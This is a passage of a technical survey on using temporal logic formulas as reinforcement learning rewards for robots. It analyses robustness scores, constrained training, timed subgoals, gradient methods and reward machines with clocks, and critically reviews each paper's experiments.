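In a harder task, the agent had to visit three goals in a fixed order, never return to one, and avoid three obstacles. Two hand-written rewards served as baselines for the formula. A discrete reward gave 5 points at the goal and −2 inside an obstacle, with extra rules for the order of the goals. A continuous reward combined the distances to goals and obstacles, with weights chosen by grid search. In the easier task, the continuous reward did about as well as the formula. In the harder one, the formula was clearly better and the discrete reward produced no useful policy. However, all the policies were compared by their TLTL scores, which only the formula's policy had been trained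 to maximise.

They also taught a real Baxter robot to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the gripper never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to stay closed until then, and to stay open afterwards. After 80 updates with 10 runs each, the robot succeeded in all 10 trials. When trained with a hand-written reward with three tuned weights, it never learned when to let go.

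The paper's printed score for "never hit the table or the toaster" takes the larger of the two margins, but it should take the smaller. As printed, a gripper inside the toaster would pass as long as it was outside the table. This is probably a misprint, since the software derives the score from the formula, but the mistake is easy to make when writing such a reward by hand.

A single reward at the end gives the learner little information about which of several hundred actions mattered. Taking the minimum of the margins is also a problem when they have different scales. Li and colleagues measured the gripper's opening from 0 to 100 and its position in metres, so they had to rescale the margins by hand to stop one requirement from dominating.

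### Scoring a sliding part of the run

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (2019), objected that a score for the whole run rewards or punishes every state in it equally. They considered formulas of the form G φ or F φ, dropped the outer operator, and scored φ separately from each step t of a short window:

r(t) = ρ(φ, t), computed only from the samples between t and the end of the window

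The learner has to wait for the window to fill, but then receives a reward for every step in it.

Their first test was a cart that balances a pole. The usual reward is 1 for every step on which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. Since a run has a fixed length, a policy can let the cart drift slowly to one side and still collect the full reward, as long as it doesn't reach the limit before time runs out. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh call this reward hacking. They replaced the reward with the formula

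G( F(|v| < 0.01) and |θ| < 2° and |x| < 0.5 )

where v is the cart's speed and θ the pole's angle. They used windows of 15 steps and a variant of the score that lies between 0 and 1. The new policy learned to balance the pole for longer, and learned it earlier in training. But the formula also has much tighter limits than the old reward, so the improvement need not come from the temporal operators. The paper plots how long the pole stayed up, not how far the cart drifted.

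The second test was a simulated quadrotor that had to fly to a random point. The formula required it never to go more than 5 seconds without being within 5 centimetres of the goal, and never to rotate faster than 5 degrees per second. The learning curves show faster learning with the formula's reward than with a hand-tuned one. However, each curve plots the policy's own reward, rescaled, so we can't tell which policy flew better by comparing their heights.

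The quadrotor test also shows how a window can change a requirement. The formula allows 5 seconds to reach the goal, but the simulator takes 200 steps per second, so the window of 100 steps lasts only half a second. A quadrotor on course to arrive after 3 seconds satisfies the formula but gets negative rewards for most of the flight. The effect is stronger near the end of a window, because only a few samples remain for evaluating "eventually".

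Adding up the window scores creates another mismatch, because "always" depends on the worst moment, while a sum lets good moments compensate for bad ones. Suppose the reward for G(x ≤ 5) is the current margin, 5 − x. A cart that sits at 0 but breaks the limit by jumping to 6 for one of its 12 steps gets a total reward of 54. Run A, which never comes near the limit, gets 47.5.

### A score designed for learning

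Later work also changed the score itself. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, extend a method they first presented at the AAAI conference in 2023. They argue that a score used as a reward does not need a reliable sign. A formula may demand more than the robot can do and still lead it to good behaviour, even if every score along the way is negative. They therefore give up the link between sign and satisfaction in order to get a smooth score without shadowing. For n requirements with scores ρ₁ to ρₙ, their "and" is

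( ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(μδ) ) / n

Here δ is a smooth estimate of the gap between the largest and smallest score, and erf is a standard S-shaped function that rises from 0 towards 1 for positive inputs. The result is the mean minus a penalty for imbalance, and it lies between the minimum and the mean. The "always" operator applies the same rule over time.

With their setting μ = 0.3, the scores {1, 1, 3} combine to 1.26 and {1, 1, 1.5} to 1.14, whereas the minimum is 1 for both. Applied to the three requirements of the cart's formula φ, the rule gives 0.89 for run A and 0.52 for run D. This correctly ranks A above D, but D's score is positive even though D violates φ.

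Singh and Saha trained policies for six simulated robots. The reward at each step was the score for the most recent part of the run. A typical formula, for a one-legged hopper, required the robot to exceed a speed of 0.5 at some point within 15 steps and to keep a safe height and body angle throughout. They compared their score with the ordinary, averaged and logarithmic scores and with the one by Varnai and Dimarogonas.

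| Robot | Distance, min/max score | Distance, best of the three others | Distance, new score | Safe runs, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 308 | 471 | 542 | no safety rule |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 14.0 | 17.3 | 100 of 100 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 85.0 | 100 of 100 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | 18.7 | 100 of 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 99 of 100 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 100 of 100 |

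The new score produced the longest distance on every robot. Singh and Saha tuned its parameters on these robots but took the other scores' parameters from earlier papers, which gives the new score some advantage. Elsewhere they report a distance of 416 for the half-cheetah after the same amount of training, which would put the new score behind the best alternative on that robot. The lead on the ant and the swimmer is too large for differences in tuning or between reported results to explain easily.

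### Using the formula as a constraint

Sometimes the formula is only part of what the designer wants. For example, a vehicle may have to satisfy it while using as little fuel as possible. Adding fuel use to the score would mean deciding how much fuel a unit of margin is worth. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, instead use one reward for performance and a separate one for the formula. Training maximises performance subject to a limit on the formula's reward.

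The usual way to solve such a problem is to maximise

(expected task reward) − λ · (expected cost − d)

where the cost measures violations, d is the permitted amount, and λ is a weight that training adjusts. When the cost exceeds d, λ rises and violations become more expensive. When the cost is below d, λ falls and the policy can concentrate on the task.

This can fail early in training because saving fuel is easier than satisfying the formula, so the policy may learn to save fuel before it ever satisfies the formula. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore train in two phases, first on the formula alone and then on the formula and fuel use together.

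*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to traffic rules. Its method, PPO-LTL, combines LTL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, and uses no robustness score. An automaton detects violations of each rule, and every violation of the same rule incurs the same fixed penalty, regardless of its size.

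In the driving simulator CARLA, the strict version of PPO-LTL had a collision rate of 0.143, against 0.262 for plain PPO. A version with a looser limit had a collision rate of 0.170 but completed 24 percent of its routes, compared with 1 percent for plain PPO. These are averages over only three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15 for the collision rates. The paper also reports an average of 154 collisions for the strict version and 8 for plain PPO, and does not explain why the strict version has more collisions but a lower collision rate.

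The limit d is hard to choose. The strict version used 0.02 and the looser one 0.1, but an intermediate limit of 0.05 gave a collision rate of 0.273. It is also unclear how much the temporal rules helped. A variant with a loose limit on collisions and no temporal rules had a collision rate of 0.193 and completed 27 percent of its routes, though that percentage varied enormously between training runs.

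In a simpler navigation task, a constrained policy without the LTL rules had the highest task reward, 23.2, compared with 17.9 and 18.6 for the two PPO-LTL versions. It achieved this by ignoring the order in which it was supposed to visit the zones, and its violation cost was 57. Anyone comparing the policies by task reward alone would have picked this one.

Constraints of this kind apply to averages, so some runs can break the rules badly if enough others keep them and the expected cost stays below d. Anyone who needs every run to comply has to check the runs individually.

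### Splitting a formula into timed subgoals

The formula F[0,160] A and F[0,160] B requires a robot to visit regions A and B within 160 steps, but leaves the order and exact times open. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) argue that this freedom is the main reason it is hard to give useful rewards along the way. If the times are fixed, for example A at step 35 and B at step 120, the task becomes a sequence of ordinary goals, and the policy can earn a reward for approaching the next one. Their method, temporal grounded policy optimisation (TGPO), chooses these times automatically and trains one policy to follow any schedule.

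**Decomposition.** TGPO rewrites a formula as two kinds of task. Reach(μ, τ) requires the condition μ at time τ, and Inv(μ, W) requires it throughout the interval W. "Always" becomes an Inv task with a known interval. "Eventually" becomes a Reach task whose time τ is a variable. "μ₁ until μ₂" becomes a Reach task for μ₂ at a variable time τ and an Inv task for μ₁ up to that time. The cart's formula φ turns into

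- Reach(x ≥ 3, τ₁), with τ₁ between 0 and 6
- Reach(|x| ≤ 1, τ₂), with τ₂ between 7 and 11
- Inv(x ≤ 5, [0, 11])

In nested formulas, the inner times are measured from the outer ones. For example, F[0,6]( x ≥ 3 and F[1,5](|x| ≤ 1) ) becomes Reach(x ≥ 3, τ) and Reach(|x| ≤ 1, τ + τ′), with τ′ between 1 and 5.

The cart has 7 × 5 = 35 possible schedules. Run A fits those with τ₁ = 3 or 4, and run B fits those with τ₁ = 5 or 6. A spatiotemporal tube requires one arrival time to be fixed before training begins, whereas TGPO trains on many and selects one at the start of each run.

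**Reward.** The policy receives the schedule and a record of its progress as additional inputs. At each step, the reward adds up four terms:

- 0.5 times the current margin for the next subgoal, which is larger the closer the robot is
- 20 for completing a subgoal
- 20 for having completed them all without breaking a constraint
- a penalty of 1.5 to 3.5, depending on the robot, for a broken constraint

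The exact robustness score is added at the last step. A subgoal counts only if the robot is in the right place at the scheduled time. If it misses one, the progress counter stops there, and the robot can't earn the rewards for later subgoals.

**Choosing the times.** Many schedules are impossible because the robot can't get from one place to the next fast enough. TGPO finds good ones with the critic, a network that PPO already trains to predict the return. The search starts from a random schedule and tries shifting one of its times by one step. It accepts the change if the predicted return V rises, and otherwise accepts it with probability e^(V_new − V_old), so it mostly visits promising schedules but can leave a poor region. During training, about half of the schedules are random, most of the others come from this search, and a few are the best found so far. Once the policy is trained, TGPO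 picks the schedule with the highest predicted return and runs the policy with it once.

Using the critic alone gave worse results than using random schedules, probably because an untrained critic directs the search to the wrong places. On the simplest system, the success rate was 80 percent with random schedules alone and 89 percent with the full mixture.

**Tasks and results.** Meng and colleagues tested five simulated systems: a point moving in a plane, a wheeled robot, an arm with seven joints, a quadrotor and a four-legged "ant". Each had ten formulas and runs of 100 steps, or 200 for the ant. In one task, a robot had to collect three keys, stay out of each door until it had the matching key, and then remain at a goal for a while:

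(not door₁) U[0,100] key₁ and (not door₂) U[0,100] key₂ and (not door₃) U[0,100] key₃ and F[80,90] G[0,5] goal

along with rules to avoid obstacles.

The five baselines trained on the robustness score or on simpler progress flags. Two used PPO with the score as a final reward and tracked past states with either a recurrent network or a stored copy of the whole trajectory. Another used flags for parts of the formula, which limited it to half the tasks. The remaining two adjusted the policy by random search or by following the gradient of a smooth score. Success rates are averages over 512 starting states, all the formulas and seven training runs.

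TGPO succeeded in 86.5 percent of cases on the quadrotor and 61.6 percent on the ant, while most baselines stayed below 10 percent on both. On the moving point, the baseline that stored its whole trajectory reached 84.1 percent, close to TGPO's 87.5. TGPO's advantage over the best baseline averaged 31.6 percent across all systems.

The test conditions favoured the baselines. Each baseline had ten attempts per starting state and only its highest-scoring attempt counted, while TGPO had one attempt. If attempts were independent, a policy that succeeds 17 percent of the time would reach a success rate of 84 percent this way. The ant's task was easier than it sounds, because every method used a pre-trained walking policy and only had to choose where the ant should go next.

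Meng and colleagues then removed parts of the reward, again for the moving point:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness score at the end only | 11.7% |
| Score and constraint penalty | 46.9% |
| Score, penalty and progress | 49.8% |
| Score, penalty and distance | 84.6% |
| All terms | 89.0% |

The distance term matters most, and it is available only because the schedule determines which goal comes next. A final score can still work well as a reward, despite the 11.7 percent result. The baseline that reached 84.1 percent used one on the same system, although it also had a full record of the past and ten attempts. That baseline did much worse on the other systems, and its success rate on the moving point dropped sharply in longer runs.

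TGPO doesn't cover "or", or formulas of the form G(F …). Together, these omissions exclude most rules about responding to events. The cart's rule to return to the centre within three steps, G( |x| > 1 → F[0,3](|x| ≤ 1) ), contains both, since "if … then" is shorthand for an "or". Meng and colleagues note that one could add a separate time variable for each moment the rule applies, but the number of variables would grow quickly, and they tested at most five. They also give no guarantee that training finds the best policy.

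### Following the gradient of the score

A reward scores a run but doesn't show how to improve it. If the simulator is differentiable, a program can calculate how the score would change if any single action changed slightly, so the learner can find the direction of improvement even from a failed run.

*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals via STL-Guided Stein Variational* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) uses such gradients to train policies. Zheng's earlier method, STL-SVPIO, only planned a fixed sequence of actions for one starting point. The new method smooths the score with the logarithmic approximation, calculates its gradient with respect to each action, and passes that gradient on to the policy's parameters.

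A policy that follows only its own gradient can get stuck, so the method trains 64 policies together. It updates each policy using an average of all 64 gradients, giving more weight to those from policies that choose similar actions. Another term pushes similar policies apart so that they don't all learn the same solution. When the formula allowed a drone to take either of two routes, on average 34 policies learned one and 30 learned the other.

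The hardest test of timing was a task called Unlock. A small drone had to stay in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter a second region within the next 2 seconds, and then return home, without entering the second region too early. The new method succeeded in 87.7 percent of cases. PPO and another common algorithm never succeeded, and a third method, which learns a model of the system, succeeded in 0.02 percent of cases. Those three were trained on shaped rewards that a coding assistant had written and refined, not on the formula.

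Two further experiments show that both the formula's score and the population of policies matter. Unlock succeeded in 45.2 percent of cases with the same 64 policies and the same kind of gradient, but with shaped rewards in place of the formula. It never succeeded with the formula and a single policy.

The method had the highest average success rate in five of six tasks, but some of those rates were low. It succeeded in 11.3 percent of cases at hitting a ball into a target with the drone, and in 5.4 percent at removing two of five pillars without toppling what stood on them. On a real drone, a policy for reaching the region indicated by a random cue succeeded in 37 of 60 flights. In 60 attempts to return a real ball, the drone hit it to the target twice, and crashed after one of those hits. Zheng and colleagues point out that the method needs an accurate differentiable simulator, which is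 hard to build for collisions. They did not compare the method with TGPO.

### Expected score and satisfaction rate

Most of these methods maximise an expected score, but a designer usually wants a high satisfaction rate, and the two can favour different policies. Suppose policy P satisfies the formula in 20 percent of its runs, scoring 5 each time, and narrowly fails in the rest, scoring −0.1. Policy Q scores 0.5 in every run, so it always satisfies the formula. Maximising expected score still selects P, because its average is 0.92.

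| Policy | Satisfaction rate | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.92 |
| Q | 100% | 0.5 |

A learner that maximises the expected score prefers P. Requiring the expected score to be positive doesn't help, because P meets that condition too.

Singh and Saha's results show how an average can mislead. They averaged each hopper policy's margin over time and over 100 runs. The policy trained with the min/max score had a mean margin of 0.68 and was safe in 99 runs. The policy trained with the averaged score had a slightly lower mean margin of 0.58, but it broke the safety rule at some point in every run.

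Capping the score reduces the problem. If no run can earn more than 0.5, P's average falls to 0.02 and Q's remains at 0.5. Any cap below 2.9 puts Q ahead. Large negative scores can still distort the average. A policy that scores 0.5 in 90 percent of runs and −5 in the rest averages −0.05, which is lower than a policy that always fails by 0.01. Tightly capping both positive and negative scores solves this but gives nearly all failures the same score, so the score no longer shows whether the policy is getting closer to success.

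If a run earns a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 for violating it, the expected reward is the satisfaction rate. But a learner that never succeeds always gets 0. In 2016, Aksaray and colleagues tried to turn this objective into a reward for each step. According to Ikemoto and Ushio, for a formula G φ, each window of the run earns −1 if it violates φ and −e^(−β) if it satisfies φ. The second value is close to 0 when β is large.

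The derivation starts from the satisfaction rate, replaces a minimum over windows with the logarithmic approximation, and then drops the logarithm because it is an increasing function. Dropping it preserves the ranking of individual runs but can change the ranking of averages. The resulting return counts violated windows, not violated runs. Suppose one policy violates exactly one window in every run, and another violates ten windows in 20 percent of its runs and none in the rest. They average 1 and 2 violated windows per run, so the first policy gets the higher average return, even though it never satisfies the formula and the second satisfies it in 80 percent of its runs.

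It therefore makes sense to train on whatever score works and choose between the finished policies by their satisfaction rate. Zheng and colleagues, for example, train on the expected smooth score, but count a run as a success only if its exact score is positive, and test each policy from 1,000 new starting conditions. The average score is still worth reporting, because the satisfaction rate doesn't distinguish a narrow failure from a severe one.

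### Can a policy still exploit the reward?

Li and colleagues used temporal logic partly because a policy can exploit a badly written reward. They mention a cleaning robot that earns points for each mess it removes and so learns to make messes first. A formula such as F G(the office is clean) removes that incentive, because cleaning twice doesn't raise the score.

But a formula constrains only what it mentions. The boat in CoastRunners could ram every other boat on its way and still satisfy "eventually cross the finish line". In the cart example, φ gives runs A and C the same score. If the cart in run C jumped to 4 instead of 3.5 on each of its three trips, it would be 1 away from both the threshold at 3 and the limit at 5, so it would score 1, twice as much as A. Training on φ would then favour three violent trips over the smooth movement that the speaker wanted.

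Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's formula against drifting has a gap of this kind. It requires the cart's speed to be almost zero every now and then. A cart that rocks back and forth near the centre meets this requirement each time it changes direction, even though it keeps moving.

Translating a formula into a reward can create further gaps. For a subgoal that requires the robot to stay in a region, TGPO's progress flag checks only whether the robot is there at the beginning and end of the interval. A robot that leaves in between still earns the 20 points for progress. The distance term and the final score discourage this, but the designer again relies on the balance between several rewards.

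Formulas also need some tuning. They replace the weights between goals with thresholds, and training can be very sensitive to these. Singh and Saha varied the threshold for forward progress in the hopper's formula. With 0.1, the hopper covered a distance of 15.9, and with 0.5 it covered 20.7. With 1, it fell over in all 100 runs without making progress. The best threshold for the hopper depended partly on what it could learn, although a threshold is supposed to state what the designer wants.

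## Giving the policy the memory a timed requirement needs

A policy that must satisfy a timed formula usually needs some memory of the run so far. When every deadline is measured from the start of the run, adding the current time to the state is enough, as with spatiotemporal tubes. The cart's rule to return to the centre within three steps of leaving it is harder, because a new countdown begins whenever the cart leaves.

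The policy can get the missing information from a list of recent states, an automaton that tracks progress, or a neural network that learns what to remember.

### Adding recent states

*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) replaces the current state with a list of the last τ states. The paper covers formulas of the form G[0,T] φ or F[0,T] φ, and the list is just long enough to evaluate φ. Its length depends on the horizon of φ, which is how far ahead one has to look to decide whether φ holds. The horizon of nested operators is the sum of the upper limits of their intervals, and the horizon of two parts joined by "and" or "or" is the larger of their two horizons.

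For a horizon h and a time step Δt, τ is h/Δt rounded up, plus 1. The part of the cart's rule after "always" has horizon 3, so the policy needs the last four positions. Each list is then long enough to determine whether φ held at its first state, and a reward that depends only on the list is Markovian.

They tested this on a 4 × 4 grid, where an agent had to keep alternating between two cells:

G[0,12]( F[0,2] A and F[0,2] B )

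The inner horizon is 2, so each list has three states, and the 16 cells give 676 possible lists. After 2,000 training runs, the agent satisfied the formula in 73.2 percent of tests when the reward depended only on whether φ held, and in 93.6 percent when it used the score of φ. The score gives partial credit for almost keeping to the schedule, so the learner could improve before its first success.

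On this grid, each additional step of history multiplies the number of lists by almost 7. A 30-step deadline would produce about 1.7 × 10²⁶ lists. A neural network doesn't have to visit every list, but it still receives 31 states and must learn which ones matter. For tasks about order, such as visiting A at some time and B at any later time, the list may have to cover the entire run. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* (2023), could not run the method on a 25 × 25 grid with three regions to visit in order. The lists grow further if the designer wants a margin in time as well as in space. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds steps of history for that purpose.

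### Automata that track progress

An automaton keeps the useful part of the past and discards the rest. Standard software translates an LTL formula into states joined by labelled transitions. For F(*far* and F *home*), which sends the cart out and back, three states are enough:

- "start", which the automaton leaves when the cart is far away
- "been far", which it leaves when the cart is home
- "done", which it never leaves

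A limit such as G(x ≤ 5) adds a fourth state for runs that have broken it.

The learner then works in the product of the cart and the automaton, where each state is a pair, such as "at rest at 0, been far". The policy takes the whole pair as input, so it can act differently at 0 before and after the trip. The simplest reward is a fixed amount for entering the accepting state, here "done", and 0 otherwise. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest satisfaction rate.

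That reward may come too late to learn from. On the 25 × 25 grid, a learner given only this reward had learned nothing useful after 50,000 rounds of training. Balakrishnan and colleagues added a reward for shortening the estimated distance through the remaining regions. The added reward has a form that doesn't change which policy is best, and the learner soon found successful runs with it.

Ordinary automata have no clocks, but they can count steps. To express "reach the goal within 15 steps", Balakrishnan and colleagues use a chain with one state per step, which leads to a rejecting state if the agent runs out of time. This works well for one deadline if all steps take the same amount of time. Overlapping deadlines can require far more states. If a valve must be open exactly 30 steps after each alarm, the automaton has to track which of the last 30 steps had an alarm, and there are about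 a billion possible patterns.

### Reward machines and SPECTRL

An acceptance automaton only separates good runs from bad ones. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, also assigns a reward to each transition. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the events just detected. For the cart, the designer could give 1 point for getting past 3 and 10 for coming home. The policy receives the machine's state as an extra input, which makes these rewards Markovian.

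The language in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, whose tool is called SPECTRL, lets the designer write the task instead of drawing the machine. It has four constructions:

- achieve b: reach a state where b is true
- φ ensuring b: carry out φ while keeping b true
- φ; ψ: carry out φ, then ψ
- φ or ψ: carry out either one

The cart's task becomes "(achieve x ≥ 3; achieve |x| ≤ 1) ensuring x ≤ 5". SPECTRL translates it into a task monitor, an automaton with registers that store real numbers, such as the smallest distance from the limit so far. The reward for a completed task is the smallest stored margin. An unfinished run receives a lower reward than any finished one, but the reward is higher the further the run got.

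The monitor also lets the policy choose when to mark a subtask as done. If the cart has just reached 3.1, the policy can record a margin of 0.1 and turn the cart back, or drive it on to 4 and record a margin of 1.

The SPECTRL paper reports a success rate of at least 97 percent on every task in its benchmark, the longest of which had five goals in a row. However, its learning curves leave out the best and worst of five training runs, and on the two longest tasks one run in five never got close to 100 percent. The language also has no time intervals, so it can't express a deadline unless the designer adds a clock to the state.

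A compact memory doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) tested a reward-machine method on five untimed tasks with each of three simulated robots. That method succeeded in 61 percent of runs on one combination of robot and task, and in less than 4 percent on each of the other 14. The paper's own method succeeded in 60 to 100 percent. It gives the policy the next goal as well as the automaton's state, and learns from failures by treating the place the robot reached as if it had been the goal. Without this relabelling, the average success rate fell from 91.5 to 12.9 percent.

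### A reward machine with clocks

Bozkurt and colleagues extended reward machines to STL in August 2026. They first translate the formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton. The clock can restart during a transition. "Alternating" means a transition can lead to several places at once, joined by "or" or "and".

Their example requires that, from some time on, whenever the position leaves the region from 3 to 5, it returns within 1 time unit:

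F G( outside → F[0,1] inside )

The automaton has five locations, which we can name as follows:

| Location | Meaning | Accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | the return rule does not apply yet | no |
| In force | the return rule applies | yes |
| Timer | the position is outside and the clock is running | no |
| On time | the position came back within the limit | yes, permanently |
| Late | the limit passed first | no, permanently |

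"Eventually" leaves open when the rule starts to apply, so at each step the automaton can either stay in "waiting" or move to "in force". The requirement is met if either option succeeds. The policy chooses between them through an extra action, alongside its ordinary one.

**Splitting at "and".** When the position is outside, the automaton must check that this excursion ends in time and also detect any later ones. It therefore continues both in "timer", with the clock reset to 0, and in "in force", and both branches must succeed. The machine gives each branch half of the probability that was in "in force", so the total over all branches stays at 1.

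The memory is a list in which each entry holds one clock value and the probability of being in each location with that clock value. A branch that resets its clock gets a new entry, while other branches only move probability within an existing entry. The policy receives the list as part of its state.

With **soft predicates**, the machine treats each measurement as if it contained noise, so a position near the edge counts as partly inside and partly outside. In the example, the chance of being inside is 0.5 + z, limited to between 0 and 1, where z is the margin 1 − |x − 4|. This chance is 0.5 at the edge, 1 from half a unit inside it, and 0 from half a unit outside it.

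The reward at each step is r times the total probability in the accepting locations. With r = 0.1, the example runs as follows:

| Step | Position | Time since last step | Chance of being inside | In force | Timer | On time | Late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | not used | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
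| 4 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

1. The policy chooses to put the rule in force, which moves all the probability there.
2. The position is just inside the region, so 0.6 stays in "in force". The other 0.4 counts as outside and splits, with 0.2 going back to "in force" and 0.2 to a new timer.
3. The position is exactly on the edge. Of the 0.8 in force, 0.4 stays, 0.2 returns after the split, and 0.2 starts a second timer. The first timer's clock stands at 0.9, which is still within the limit. Half of its 0.2 therefore moves to "on time", and the other half stays.
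4. The position is well inside. The second timer's clock reads 0.3, so all of its 0.2 moves to "on time". The first clock reads 1.2, so the 0.1 still there moves to "late".

From now on, the reward can never exceed 0.09. With ordinary yes-or-no predicates, every reward would have been 0.1, because the position was inside the region or on its edge at steps 2, 3 and 4. The lost 0.1 is a penalty for spending two steps in a row close to the edge.

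### The two runs of the cart again

The same construction distinguishes the two runs that a Markovian reward on position and velocity could not. One run returned to the centre after two steps and the other after four. With yes-or-no predicates, r = 0.1 and the rule in force from the start, the rewards are:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, return in time | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
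| Reward | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Positions, return too late | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

Just before the final push, the cart is at rest at 2 in both runs, but the oldest clock in the list reads 1 in the first run and 3 in the second. The same push therefore leads to different rewards. The first run recovers the full reward of 0.1, while the second never again gets more than 0.05.

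Under the splitting rule, each step outside the centre halves the probability in "in force", and the half that leaves never returns. After ten such steps, only about a thousandth is left, so the reward hardly depends on whether the cart returns on time from later trips. This could be a problem in tasks that require the same response many times.

### What a high return guarantees

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that if a policy's expected return is 1, the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. The proof relies on the discount. In accepting locations the discount factor is 1 − r, so a full reward of r at every step adds up to exactly 1:

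r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + … = 1

Any probability in a non-accepting location lowers the total. A return of 1 therefore means all branches were in accepting locations at every step, and no requirement failed.

Few useful policies can meet that condition exactly. In a task such as "go to A, then to B", the automaton is in a non-accepting location until the robot reaches B. To keep the resulting loss small, the theory uses a discount factor of 1 − r² in non-accepting locations, which is much closer to 1. With r = 0.01, spending 50 steps there only reduces the return to about 0.995.

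All the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, the training software's default. A reward of 1 received after 50 steps therefore contributes 0.61 to the return, which favours speed over reliability. A policy that succeeds after 50 steps in only 70 percent of runs gets an average return of 0.42, higher than the 0.37 for a policy that always succeeds after 100 steps.

A return below 1 is also hard to interpret. Bozkurt and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction, because a policy that chooses badly at an "or" can fail to get credit for a good run. But averaging over the branches of an "and" can push the return above that probability. If the late cart stays at the centre after coming back, and the discount is 0.9 throughout, its return is about 0.47, although it has certainly broken the rule. Measuring the satisfaction rate directly is therefore safer.

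The memory's list of entries could grow without end, because each new countdown may need its own entry and the time between observations can be any real number. The experiments capped the list at 50 entries. When it is full, the machine discards any new entry and counts its probability as failure, so a policy can lose reward even if it meets every deadline.

### Five control tasks with and without a deadline

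Bozkurt and colleagues tested their machine in five simulated environments from the standard Gymnasium collection: a cart with a pole, and the Reacher, Pusher, Fetch and Adroit robot arms and hands. In each, they scaled a horizontal position so the same formulas applied. In their two-region task, the partial formula covers only the order of visits and the outer limits, and the full formula adds the 30-step deadline for returning to the middle.

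They trained every policy with PPO for 400,000 steps, using five random seeds, and tested it on 100 runs at regular intervals. The other policies received either the last 5, 50 or 500 positions or the output of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that learns to summarise the past. Their reward at each step was the formula's robustness score, computed from the run so far.

With the partial formula, policies with the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1. The others did worse, except on Fetch, where they were competitive. When the formula included the deadline, the other policies' results fell sharply, while policies with the reward machine stayed at or near the best possible satisfaction rate. On Fetch, policies with the reward machine did better with the deadline than without it, perhaps because the deadline gave more feedback.

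Runs last at most 500 steps, so a policy that received 500 positions had the complete history of the signal. Missing information therefore doesn't explain its failure. It may have had trouble finding the relevant part of the history, or learning from the robustness score. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because policies with the reward machine received both a different memory and a different reward. Training a policy with the memory list and the robustness score would help tell them apart.

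Replacing the soft predicates with yes-or-no ones made little difference to the satisfaction rate but usually lowered the robustness score. With the soft predicates in these experiments, a robot had to go 1 unit past a target's boundary for full credit and began to lose reward 1 unit before a safety limit, which directly encouraged larger margins.

The results appear only as curves, which makes smaller differences hard to judge. A filter also replaces each value on the curves with the highest one nearby, which hides temporary drops in performance. The average scores count every negative score as 0, so they don't show how badly a run failed.

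### Machines drawn by hand, with STL events

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, had combined the two ideas differently in April. In their method, the designer draws the reward machine and chooses its rewards, and STL formulas define the events that trigger its transitions. A formula's final score may still be unknown during a run, so the software computes the lowest and highest values it could take. A transition can then require, for example, that the lowest possible score be above 0.

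Their first task is to pick up a key and open a door on a grid. The machine has one state for each stage, and they compared it with plain PPO over five training runs per grid size:

| Grid | Mean reward with the machine | Mean reward with plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.949 | 0.176 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.977 | 0.782 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.979 | 0.197 |

A success earns nearly 1 and a failure earns 0. On the 12 × 12 grid, plain PPO's mean and standard deviation match what would result if one training run learned the task and four failed. The same is true on the smallest grid, so size alone doesn't explain the failures. As with the STL reward machine, the comparison changes two things at once, because this machine gives the policy a memory and also rewards it for picking up the key.

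In a second task, a cart with a pole has to visit a region on the left and then stay in one on the right. The machine gives 1 point per step at first, 2 after the first visit, and 10 while the cart is in the second region. Some policies settled for 2 points and never went right. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues described this behaviour with a formula and added a second machine that ends the run when it holds:

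F[100,200] G[0,300]( x < 0 )

Of ten training runs without this rule, some ended with a total reward of around 800. With it, all ten reached about 3,000.

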